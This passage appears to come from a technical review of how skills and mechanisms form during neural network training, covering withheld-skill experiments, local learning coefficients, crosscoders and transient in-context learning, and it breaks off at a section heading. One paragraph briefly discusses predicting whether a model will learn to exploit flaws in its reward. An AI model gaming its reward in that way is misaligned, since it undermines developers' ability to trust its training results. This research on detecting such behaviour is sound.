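The models that received no training on check gave about half of their probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. But when Marosi and Antal looked only at the legal replies, the models' top choice was the move actually played 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% by chance. The models could choose sensibly among the legal replies but had not learned to avoid the illegal ones. With a single accuracy score, the skill would have looked mostly missing.

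To find out where the partial skill came from, they withheld training on related positions too. In these, the king is not in check, but some move that the piece could normally make would expose it to attack. They measured the contribution of the rest of the data by a number τ, which satisfies

τ/(1 + τ) = (odds of a legal escape without training on check) / (odds with full training).

Withholding the related positions reduced τ by 63%, compared with 33% and 19% for random removals. If τ starts at 0.15, a 63% reduction lowers the ratio of the odds from 13% to about 5%. The larger drop is evidence of dependence, because the researchers changed the training on one skill and measured the effect on another. Random removals reduced τ by roughly the share of positions they removed, so part of the 63% may come from having less data.

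Returning the withheld data gave a second kind of evidence. From the best checkpoints, models learned to escape check with less than 1% of the tokens that a new model needed, or up to 7.5% if we count the steps needed to restart training. To test whether a well-trained model would learn any rule this quickly, Marosi and Antal made a control rule by shuffling the labels of the correct moves. New models learned the true and shuffled rules at almost the same speed, but the partly trained models needed between 2.4 and 16 times as many tokens for the shuffled one. Their earlier learning therefore helped with this skill in particular.

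The result also held for a language model with 7 billion weights that had received no training on naming the capitals of countries. The model needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a false assignment of capitals as to learn the true one when training started from its final checkpoint, compared with 1.3 times as many when it started from scratch.

These experiments also show that a network may learn what we call one skill as several separate skills. Marosi and Antal took a small model whose training data had contained no checks and trained it on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player cannot block. The probability of a legal move rose from 0.57 to 0.90 on other knight checks, but fell slightly, from 0.39 to 0.35, where blocking was the only legal reply. A learning order that listed "getting out of check" as a single skill would not show this difference.

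Test scores were a poor guide to how close a model was to learning a skill. In the same study, a model trained on written descriptions of molecules, but not on the digit that closes a ring of atoms, gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004. Two training steps after the missing data was restored, the probability was 0.36. Among models that scored close to their minimum on a withheld skill, the score predicted which of two would learn it with less data only 53% of the time. A measure based on each model's general progress was right 85% of the time. A skill can therefore emerge late even though most of what it needs formed much earlier, because one last small piece was missing.

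Withholding a skill from training can reveal a dependence that does not follow the logic of the task. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes transformers that learn addition with the digits of the answer written in reverse, units first. In normal arithmetic, the lower digits do not depend on the thousands digit, because carrying goes from right to left. But replacing the thousands digits in the training data with random ones kept the model from learning any of the lower digits. The model seems to have needed the higher digit to learn the lower ones, the reverse of what a person listing the task's components would predict. The random digits may also have disrupted training more generally, so a control with equally noisy but irrelevant digits would make the result more convincing.

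### Changing the order of the data

Several experiments from 2026 keep the skills the same but change when a model sees the data for them. They show that training on one skill first can help a model learn another, even when the first skill is not part of the second.

In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), transformers learned to continue sequences in which each number follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. With some of the inputs hidden, models trained on two rules at once failed to learn both within 1,200 passes through the data. Models that mastered one rule before the second was added did learn both. Their accuracy on the first rule fell when the second was added, then recovered. Neither rule is a component of the other, so the benefit of learning them in order does not show that one skill is built on the other. Learning the first rule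 may instead have led the model to form mechanisms that work for both.

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, tested a more distant kind of preparation by first training a model on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a rule such as "P implies Q, and P, therefore Q". They then discarded the parts of the model tied to logical symbols and trained the rest on about 100 billion tokens of English. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, this model reached an average accuracy of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of English than a model that started from random weights.

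Under the definition in *Skill-it!*, these language skills would depend on formal logic, although logic is not plausibly a component of forming plurals. The definition is therefore too broad for deciding what a skill consists of. A control like the shuffled chess rule helps by showing whether earlier learning prepares a model for one particular skill or for learning in general. Preparing models with algorithms such as sorting did not improve final accuracy, which was 76.8%, compared with 77.3% for no preparation and 87.4% for logic. But Cheng and colleagues ran each condition only once at full length. They also kept only tasks on which at least one of the specially prepared models had reached 80%, which may have favoured those models.

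Changing the order of the data can also remove a stage of learning that seemed essential. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) reports that presenting the same examples in a fixed, structured order eliminates the delay in grokking. The network moves towards the trigonometric solution from its first pass through the data and skips the memorisation phase. If this holds up, memorising before generalising is a result of the usual random order of training, and the general solution does not depend on it.

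The broad phases of language model training seem to depend less on the order of the training data. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on the same text samples, either in random order or sorted by word frequency, the age at which people learn the words, or verb variety. They used a statistical model to divide the smallest network's training runs into phases, based on 14 measurements of its weights and layers. Runs with different orders went through a shared sequence of phases but spent different amounts of time in each.

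These phases describe the weights, so skills could still have appeared in a different order within them. The sorting did affect some skills by the end of training. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 percentage points on average, although not in the model with 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

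Elgaar and Amiri warn that sorting the samples also changed which sources the models read at each stage. The frequency order put more computer code early and more general web pages late, so the effects might come from the sources rather than from how common the words were. The checkpoints would still allow a useful test of the implicit curriculum, since every run contains the same total amount of each kind of text. Researchers could find composites whose most relevant text came early in one order and late in another, and check whether models still learned them after their components. If so, the timing of exposure would be a less likely explanation for why skills are learned in that order.

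## Can internal change be found without knowing what to look for?

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished algorithm before they could define their progress measures, and Liu and colleagues had to write the tasks whose order they recorded. Neither approach can find a skill or mechanism that nobody has thought of.

The overall loss is not much help because it blurs separate changes together. Suppose a network learns ten skills one after another, each steadily lowering the loss by 0.1 over 100 steps. The loss then falls in a straight line for 1,000 steps, and the curve doesn't show where one skill ends and the next begins. To find such changes, researchers have split the loss into smaller parts, measured the shape of the loss around a network's weights, and followed a shared list of features from checkpoint to checkpoint.

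### Splitting the loss

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss both by example and by direction in the space of weights. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to all the weights, some up and some down. Splitting by example alone isn't enough because one answer can depend on several skills. To get the tens digit right in 457 + 268 = 725, the network must add 5 and 6 and carry 1 from the units, so the loss curve for that digit mixes progress on both skills.

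Their method, POLCA (projection oriented loss change allocation), has three steps:

1. At regular checkpoints, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, leaving out any overlap with directions already chosen. Discard directions along which the average loss rose over training, since the weights mostly oscillate along them.
2. For each example and each direction, estimate how much the movement of the weights along that direction changed the example's loss.
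3. Add up these changes over time, which gives every example a separate learning curve for each direction. Within each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The estimate in the second step is gd + ½cd², where g is the slope of the example's loss along the direction, d is how far the weights moved along it, and c is the curvature. With a slope of −2, a movement of 0.1 and a curvature of 10, the estimated change in loss is −0.2 + 0.05, or −0.15.

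Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a three-layer transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digits by place, but not by whether they involved a carry. In the best group, 51.4% of the digits involved a carry. With random digits, a carry reaches the tens place 45% of the time and the hundreds place 49.5% of the time, so this group was little better than one chosen by place alone. In POLCA's best group, 97.3% of the digits involved a carry.

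They also looked for hidden breakthroughs, defined as changes that come after the overall loss levels off at about step 1,000. They dated each curve by its sharpest bend. In 35.5% of POLCA's groups, the average date fell after step 1,000, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. But even a nearly smooth curve has a sharpest bend, so this count is better evidence that the changes came late than that they were sudden.

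The number of hidden breakthroughs also depends heavily on the choice of directions. With random directions, only 3.1% of the groups had one, yet 90.2% of the examples in the best group still had a carry. The evidence that examples with a carry develop together is therefore fairly robust.

The arithmetic test relied partly on knowing what to look for. Kangaslahti and colleagues identified the best group by checking groups against labels for carrying, and they chose the grouping settings that worked best on this task. Someone who had never thought of carrying would have had to inspect groups from up to 50 directions without knowing which mattered.

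Their second test came closer to that situation. They trained a model with 40 million weights on Wikipedia and labelled the groups by part of speech. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple label. One group contained places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved the opposite way from the loss on similar phrases, such as items in a list. Groups based on ordinary loss curves showed only that the model improved early at finishing nouns made of several tokens. The researchers refined the labels by hand after reading the most typical examples, so a comparison with random groups would help show how easily such labels arise by chance.

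A POLCA group is evidence that certain examples improved together, at a certain time, as the weights moved in a certain direction. It does not show what the network computes for those examples. The direction can involve every weight, so it doesn't identify a particular head or layer. A researcher could test whether the direction is linked to carrying by undoing the movement along it in the finished network and checking whether the network then fails more on carries than on other digits.

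### Measuring the shape of the loss

The second method needs no list of examples or skills. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe for models in which different parameter settings can make the same predictions. Neural networks are such models. In the two-weight network, for example, the output depends only on the product ab.

Near a local minimum of the loss, the weight settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum fill a volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, in some cases with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. A high value means that most ways of changing the weights soon raise the loss, and a low value means that the weights can change in many ways without much effect on the loss.

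With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is within ε of its minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Dividing ε by 10,000 shrinks the first interval 100-fold but the second only 10-fold. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to λ. When the loss is a sum of terms like these, each in a different weight, their contributions add, so λ for w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1.

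Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves λ unchanged. For a loss of 100w², the interval is ten times shorter than for w², but it shrinks at the same rate, so λ is still 1/2. λ is closer to a count of the directions the data constrain than to a measure of how tightly the data constrain them.

Different solutions can also have the same coefficient, λ. In the two-weight network with a target of 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². At both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), λ is 1/2 because the loss constrains one direction and leaves the other free, yet the two settings produce different hidden activity. A change in λ is therefore evidence that something about the network has changed, but a constant λ is poor evidence that the network has stayed the same.

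Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a network with millions of weights. Researchers estimate λ by starting from a checkpoint and moving the weights at random, with one pull towards low loss and another back towards the starting point. The more the loss rises on average, the higher the estimate. The theory assumes that the starting point is a minimum, which a checkpoint partway through training usually isn't, so the estimates need care.

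### A programme built on transitions

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed using such measurements to study how structure forms inside networks. They hoped to detect when a network's structure changes, trace the change to a subset of the weights, and work out how it fits with the existing structure. Their working hypothesis was that networks acquire enough of their knowledge in phase transitions for researchers to organise their work around these transitions.

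Watanabe's theory gives a reason to expect transitions in a Bayesian learner, one that weighs every possible setting of the weights by how well it explains the data. After n examples, such a learner favours the region of weights with the lowest value of approximately

n × loss + λ log n.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 5, and another has a loss of 0.09 and a coefficient of 20. The learner uses the first until it has trained on about 14,400 examples, then switches to the second, which is more accurate but more complex.

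Gradient descent, however, follows a single path through the weights and does not compare regions in this way. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* acknowledges that the two kinds of transition might differ, and conjectures that most reported transitions in training are of Watanabe's kind. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the proposal, called the relation between the two a missing piece of the theory. A small 2023 study gives the conjecture some support. In it, both Bayesian inference and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated coefficient changed suddenly when they did.

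The proposal lists four ways the programme could fail. Transitions might account for too little of what a network learns, or happen so often that finding them simplifies nothing. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures they produce might be too isolated to combine into an account of the whole network.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested the idea on a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights and no MLPs. They estimated the coefficient throughout training and divided the run into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off. Then they searched for changes in the model's behaviour and internals that might explain each stage.

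| Training steps | Change in behaviour | Change inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicts from the current token alone | None reported |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common phrases of three or four tokens | Begins to use the positions of tokens |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | None reported | Previous-token heads develop |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Learns in context | Induction heads form |
| After 17,000 | None found | None found |

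These stages cover the whole run, so any change would have fallen inside one of them. Only a change that lines up with a boundary counts as evidence. The clearest match is at the first boundary, around step 900, where the coefficient levelled off and the model's predictions came closest to those based on the current token alone. In the last stage, the researchers' measurements may have missed a real change, or the boundary at step 17,000 may mark nothing of interest.

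During the third stage the coefficient fell, so by this measure the model became simpler as it learned. The theory of deep linear networks, in which training adds one mode after another, doesn't account for this. Hoogland and colleagues saw longer declines in a second transformer, which learned to infer linear relationships from examples in its input. While its coefficient fell, many weights that scale its final internal vector dropped to zero, and the model got worse on unusually large inputs even as it improved on typical ones. They conjecture that the vanishing weights explain part of the fall. If so, the coefficient detected a real change in the network's structure, though not necessarily a new way of computing the answer.

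### From the whole network to single heads

A single number for the whole network shows when something changed but not where. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues addressed this by letting only one attention head's weights vary while they estimated the local learning coefficient. They could also measure the loss on one kind of text, such as computer code, to find out what a head specialised in.

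In a two-layer model, heads with the same role had similar curves over training, although the measure did not need a list of roles in advance. Heads with high coefficients tended to memorise multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have other tokens in between. Heads with low coefficients tended to follow a simple procedure, such as induction.

The researchers also found a circuit that nobody had described before. Until about the end of the third training stage, heads in both layers memorised simple multigrams independently. The first-layer heads then began to forget some of theirs and to support the second-layer heads, which moved on to harder patterns such as nested brackets. To check that the two groups worked together, the researchers used the weights to measure how much each second-layer head read from each first-layer head's output. These scores changed direction at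 the same time for all the first-layer multigram heads.

This is the programme's best answer to the complaint that it only rediscovers what people already know. But the per-head coefficients showed only which heads had changed and when. To work out what the circuit did, the researchers had to examine what the heads had memorised and how they were connected. The connection scores show that one head could use another's output, but ablating both groups would test more directly whether the model relied on the pair.

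### A test against a known circuit at larger scale

The coefficient is fairly easy to check against known structure in small models. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) checked it on all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They first identified, using only interventions, a circuit of 26 heads and MLPs that helps the model choose the right closing bracket. Removing the part of the activity that recorded which brackets were still open lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size had little effect.

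They then measured the geometry of each of the 144 heads and MLPs. Their main measure was how strongly small random changes to a component's weights disturbed the model's predictions. They compared changes in this measure between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of ablating the same component. The median rank correlation was 0.51 after they controlled for overall loss, weight size and training time.

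That is only limited evidence that geometry can show which components are taking on a role, because most of the agreement came from a trend that all the components shared. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's geometry with the typical ablation effect across the whole model, the correlation was 0.50. The agreement was also only slightly stronger inside the circuit (0.56) than outside it (0.49), so the measure could not have picked out the circuit.

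Another measure, which counts constrained directions and so is closer to the local learning coefficient, was more specific to each component. But for the components in the circuit, its changes were almost unrelated to changes in the ablation effect (0.09). Ji and colleagues explain that these components gained influence mainly along directions that the data already constrained. A circuit can therefore become much more important while the coefficient stays nearly constant. For example, the weight w matters far more with a loss of 100w² than with a loss of w², but λ is 1/2 in both cases.

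Turning a component's output slightly up or down gave the measure that tracked ablation best, with a correlation of 0.97 between changes in the two. Such an adjustment is close to a small ablation, so the agreement is less surprising.

Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating the coefficient in a model this large. The random wandering moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the estimates may partly describe other networks rather than the checkpoint itself. When the weights were tethered tightly enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected the tether and almost nothing about the model. They therefore limited their own measurements to changes that kept the predictions nearly the same. Even so, the geometry's score for ranking components by their ablation effect at the final checkpoint was 0.64 on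 artificial strings of brackets but 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where they had not identified a circuit.

### One list of features for every checkpoint

Neither a direction in the weights nor a coefficient describes what a network represents. Sparse autoencoders come closer, since people can often name a feature from the text that activates it. But if researchers train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, feature 12 in one may not correspond to feature 12 in the next.

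Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, solved this with a crosscoder, which learns a single list for all the checkpoints together. For each token of text, the crosscoder takes in the activity from every checkpoint and computes one shared set of feature strengths, most of them zero. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activity separately. If f is the shared set of strengths, the reconstruction for checkpoint t is

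âₜ = Wₜf + bₜ

where bₜ is a constant vector and each column of Wₜ is the vector that represents one feature at that checkpoint. A feature therefore counts as the same one throughout training if it is active on the same text, even if the network encodes it in a different direction later on.

Training penalises the crosscoder for reconstruction errors and for using long vectors for active features. If a feature doesn't help reconstruct the activity at step 500, its vector for that checkpoint shrinks almost to zero. The vector's length therefore shows how strongly the feature is present, and comparing the directions of its vectors at different checkpoints shows whether its encoding has rotated.

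Ge and colleagues used 32 checkpoints from each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features were present in the random starting weights, dipped briefly and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, when the directions of most features also changed drastically. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so the timing can't be much more precise.

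To test whether simple features come first, they had a language model rate the complexity of 100 random features from 1 to 5. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.309, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing. The order was clearer for types of feature defined by rules. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction features mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

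We can't tell from those dates when the model's induction heads formed. If they formed as early as in Olsson and colleagues' models, they were in place before step 3,000. Pythia may have been slower to form them, or a feature in a middle layer could become distinct long after the heads that contribute to it. The order of the features fits the idea that induction builds on information about the previous token, but this evidence has the same weakness as the order of skills, because simpler features might come first even if the later ones did not use them.

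Some features formed abruptly and others gradually, so a researcher who looked only for transitions would miss the gradual ones.

A new crosscoder feature is evidence that a recognisable kind of text now produces a distinct pattern of activity, which is a more specific claim than a change in the coefficient supports. To test whether the smaller model used its features, Ge and colleagues estimated how much each one contributed to a task, then ablated the most important. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk". On all the tasks they tested, removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few tens was enough to recover it.

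The shared list prevents a crosscoder from showing one feature gradually changing its meaning, because a feature must be active on the same text at every checkpoint where it exists. If a network first represented plural nouns for people and later extended the same pattern to all plural nouns, the crosscoder would probably show one feature fading while another appeared. A feature that seems new may therefore be an older one whose meaning changed. Such cases may be common, since Barez and colleagues cite evidence that individual features start out noisy and only later settle on a coherent meaning.

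### Detecting a change and predicting one

Barez and colleagues criticise work on the local learning coefficient as largely retrospective. Researchers detect transitions in a finished run and match them to events they already know about, and nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. Barez and colleagues make nearly the same criticism of other internal warning signs, including progress measures.

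Analysing a training run after it ends makes a method look more reliable than it is, because the researcher can adjust how much to smooth a curve and choose which behaviours to compare with it. False alarms are also hard to count, because a stage boundary that matches no known event, such as the last one in Hoogland and colleagues' language model, may be a mistake or a discovery. Someone monitoring that run live would have had to decide at step 17,000 whether to act on the boundary.

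A reader of *Towards Developmental Interpretability* asked in the comments whether one could look at a network and see the algorithm it was going to grok. Daniel Murfet, one of the programme's founders, replied that training and test performance lag behind transitions, and that in small models the coefficient seemed to show earlier that a transition was under way. He did not know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it began to form. He guessed that the transition itself contains the information needed to understand the new structure, so researchers would not have to follow its formation step by step.

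This supports a more modest use of the method. A detector that only recognises a transition in progress could still help researchers choose which checkpoints and components to examine, and guiding the use of other tools in this way was one of the programme's original aims. The multigram circuit suggests that this can work. But preventing a dangerous ability from forming would require a warning before the transition had gone far.

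Researchers have predicted some changes in advance, mostly from behaviour or from a theory of a particular mechanism. Varma and colleagues' prediction of ungrokking, for example, came from their theory, not from a detector. In Barez and colleagues' survey, one method fine-tunes small models on a task and uses the results to predict whether an ability will emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Another uses measurements such as the diversity of a model's outputs to predict whether it will learn to exploit flaws in its reward. Given one case where this later happened and one where it didn't, the method ranks the first as riskier 82% of the time. Neither method identifies the mechanism that is about to form.

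Existing checkpoints would allow a fairer test of the internal methods. Researchers could develop a detector on one of the ten PolyPythias runs of a given size, fix its settings, and apply it to the other nine, one checkpoint at a time. At each alarm, before looking at any later checkpoint, they would have to record which component was changing and what ability they expected to follow. They could then count successes, false alarms and missed transitions, and compare the results with those obtained from the learning curves alone.

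## Does what forms early survive to the end of training?

Correctly detecting a new mechanism at step 2,000 of a training run doesn't show that the network still uses it at step 143,000. Researchers have followed several mechanisms long enough to check. Some disappeared, and others survived in a different role.

### Choosing between two names

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested Pythia models on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. They scored each model by subtracting its logit for the repeated name from its logit for the right one. (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities.) The difference is positive when the model gives the right name the higher logit, which would happen half the time by chance.

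The model with 160 million weights favoured the right name on about half the prompts at first, on only 31.7% at step 2,000, and on nearly all of them later. The models with 410 million and one billion weights dropped to 29.3% and 36.3% before they recovered. The smallest model's loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000, so its temporary decline in choosing the right name could not be seen from the loss alone.

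The dip recurred in nine PolyPythia runs that differed in their random seed, data order or starting weights. Accuracy at the lowest point ranged from 14.7% to 36.3% and averaged 27.7%. New names and new sentence templates gave similar results. The 160-million-weight model favoured the right name in only one of 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording. These figures only measure which of the two names the model favoured. At step 2,000, the model gave the repeated name a probability of about 2.4% and the right name 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts neither name was its top prediction.

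To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin used separate prompts to select attention heads that seemed to favour the repeated name. They then replaced each head's output at the last position with its average over prompts in which no name was repeated. At the lowest point, this raised the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160-million-weight model, 0.29 in the 410-million one and 0.38 in the largest. On a stricter measure, in which the right name also had to gain on a third name absent from the prompt, the improvement was clear only in the two smaller models.

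A further experiment showed that these heads copy names. The researchers replaced only the information the heads read at the repeated name's first mention, using information from a prompt with the other name there. The heads' contribution shifted towards the substituted name.

In the finished 160-million-weight model, another head does much to correct the error. It attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. The share of its attention on that mention rose from 0.9% at step 2,000 to 85% at step 3,000 and 93% by the end of training.

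Dahiya and Blondin then copied this head's final weights into the model at step 2,000 and left everything else alone. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849. The finished model's difference is +3.790, so the transplant covered

(0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753) ≈ 35%

of the distance. The same experiment covered 68% in the 410-million-weight model and 41% in the largest. The early models must already have contained much of the information that the suppressing head needs, since the transplanted weights worked on the early model's own activity. But the head is only part of the later solution. With it disabled in the finished models, accuracy was still 78%, 90% and 99%, in order of size.

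### A representation that changes from harmful to useful

The researchers also disrupted the model's internal activity at single words, over a few layers. In one version, they replaced the activity at the second "John" with activity from a prompt with a different name there. In the other, they used random vectors of the same length. The table gives the change in the logit difference for the 160-million-weight model.

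| Activity replaced | Replacement | Step 2,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated name, second mention | From another prompt | +0.95 | −4.12 |
| Repeated name, second mention | Random | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| Repeated name, first mention | Random | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| Name mentioned once | Random | −3.54 | −9.06 |

Early in training, the model did better without its representation of the second mention, but by the end it depended on that representation, presumably because the suppressing head reads it. A probe trained to detect repeated names might have succeeded at both checkpoints without revealing this difference. The random vectors had nearly the same effect as activity from another prompt, so the change came from losing whatever the model represented there.

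Disrupting the first mention helped the finished model about as much as it had helped the early one, which suggests that the finished model still copies the repeated name but that suppression now outweighs the copying. This evidence is indirect, because the disruption removes everything the model represents at that word. But it is a reason not to assume that when an error disappears, the mechanism behind it has disappeared too.

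Dahiya and Blondin found related reversals in two GPT-2 training runs, in OLMo, and on a task where the model must complete a war's end date with a year later than the start year. On that task, disrupting the start year still helped the 410-million-weight Pythia model when it was already right 55% of the time. A representation's role can therefore reverse without accuracy falling below chance. Dahiya and Blondin do not claim that all these models use the same circuit, and they leave open why copying comes first. Suppression may be useless until there is a copied name to suppress, or the training data may determine the order.

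### Neurons left over from early training

A part can also stay in place after it has lost its job, as Saphra suggests of neurons in image classifiers that respond to a single class. Researchers measure how selective such a neuron is by

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activity for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron with an average of 3 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.5.

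Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that ablating highly selective neurons did little harm to a network's overall accuracy. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) pointed out that such ablations can mislead when several neurons do the same job, and that they cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons.

They therefore penalised selectivity during training. In one small classifier, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2%. In another, a milder reduction raised accuracy by more than 2%. This is good evidence that those networks could do without most of their selectivity, but it doesn't explain why networks develop selectivity.

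Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked class-selective neurons through the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. In the network's early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, fell over the next few passes, and then settled. Ablating the most selective neurons did more damage in the first few passes than later, although the trend was unclear in one of the three groups of layers. Even in those first few passes, ablating random neurons did more damage than ablating the most selective ones.

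The researchers suggest that the network is almost linear early in training, so later layers can pass along crude guesses from earlier ones. In support of this, they found that early and late layers had much more similar representations at the start of training than afterwards.

To test whether the early peak mattered, they applied a strong penalty on selectivity, starting at different points in training. Networks penalized from the start had lower accuracy for the rest of training, while those penalized only after one to five passes did about as well as networks without the penalty. The selective neurons thus contributed to the answers for several passes, but they seem to have been necessary for learning well only during the first.

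Two further results weaken the claim that the early peak is essential. A penalty one-twentieth as strong did no harm even when applied from the start, so the stronger penalty may have disrupted the beginning of training in other ways. When the researchers switched off the strong penalty after a few passes, the networks slowly recovered, so missing the peak did lasting harm only if the penalty stayed on.

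Ranadive and colleagues call the selective neurons in a finished network a vestige of early training. The ablations support this for the early and middle layers, but not for the last layers, where selective neurons remain important throughout training. But the selectivity curves are averages over groups of layers, so some neurons that are selective at the end may have become so later. To show that a particular neuron is a vestige, a researcher would need to show that it was selective and useful early in training and is no longer useful in the finished network.

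### In-context learning that fades

*The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model that has become able to learn from examples in its input can lose this ability while its training loss is still falling. The paper uses "persistence" for the common assumption that language models keep the ability as long as the loss keeps falling.

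The researchers trained 12-layer transformers that were given eight pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and had to label a ninth. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. A network could copy the label from one of those three, or it could memorise each character's label, which stayed the same throughout training. To measure copying alone, the researchers tested the networks with labels of 0 and 1 assigned at random in each sequence.

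Accuracy on this test rose above chance, peaked, and then declined while the training loss continued to fall. Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the decline did not appear in its results. Making the networks wider slowed the loss of in-context learning, but making them deeper did not reliably prevent it.

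This is the reverse of grokking, and Varma and colleagues' theory of circuit efficiency suggests a way to change the outcome. A moderate penalty on large weights seemed to stop the decline for as long as the researchers trained, which suggests that copying needed smaller weights than memorising. The researchers did not test large language models, but the decline came later when the data had many classes, some much more common than others, as natural language does.

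### Two strategies that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a two-layer transformer small enough for them to trace what replaced the copying. Their network saw only two labelled pictures before the one it had to label.

By the end of training, the network used a hybrid strategy. It had memorised which label belonged to each character, but it could use this knowledge only when the label appeared somewhere in the input. The finished network chose the right label over the other one 98.7% of the time when the right label appeared beside the wrong picture, but did barely better than chance when it was missing. To compare this strategy with copying, the researchers swapped the two labels in the input, so that copying would give the swapped label and the hybrid would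 give the memorised one. The network mostly gave the swapped label early in training and the memorised one at the end.

Both strategies used the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label and copy it to the output. During the copying phase, these heads were ordinary induction heads, working with previous-token heads in the first layer. Later, the first-layer heads attended to their own positions instead, and the second-layer heads used what the network had memorised to find labels.

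The researchers checked this by combining the fully trained second layer with the first layer from each earlier checkpoint. Except during the initial plateau, the combined networks behaved almost exactly like the original checkpoints. The second layer's function therefore hardly changed after the plateau, even though the network's strategy did.

The induction heads survived in the sense that they still copied labels at the end of training, but they no longer did so by matching the current picture to an earlier one. Ablating them at that point would correctly show that they were important, but someone who had watched them form could easily take this as confirmation that the network still learned from its examples. A test of the finished network therefore has to check what a part does as well as whether it matters.

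Sharing parts also helps explain why copying appeared at all. When the researchers trained a new network on data that only copying could solve, it made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly if they gave it the second layer from a network that was using the hybrid strategy by the end of training. That layer might have retained something from the network's earlier period of copying, so they repeated the experiment with layers from a network trained only on data that required the hybrid. Layers saved after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still helped, but those saved earlier or later did not.

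The two strategies therefore cooperate in the second layer and compete for the first. Singh and colleagues express this in a small mathematical model. Their version uses vectors, but with single numbers whose targets are all 1, the loss is

[(1 − abc)² + μ] × (1 − dbc)² + α(ad)²

Here b and c are the shared parts, a is the part that only copying needs, and d is the part that only the hybrid needs. The last term penalises having both a and d. The loss is μ when copying is complete (a = b = c = 1 and d = 0) and zero when the hybrid is complete (d = b = c = 1 and a = 0). In the researchers' simulation, d took longer to learn than a, so copying appeared first and then faded.

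If μ were zero, copying would be as good as the hybrid and should persist. Singh and colleagues reasoned that copying was at a disadvantage because the network had to match two different drawings of the same character, so they trained networks on data where the relevant example was identical to the drawing to be labelled. Copying persisted in the small network and showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer one. This result supports their account better than the simulation does, because they built the simulation to reproduce a decline they already knew about.

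### Induction heads that take on another task

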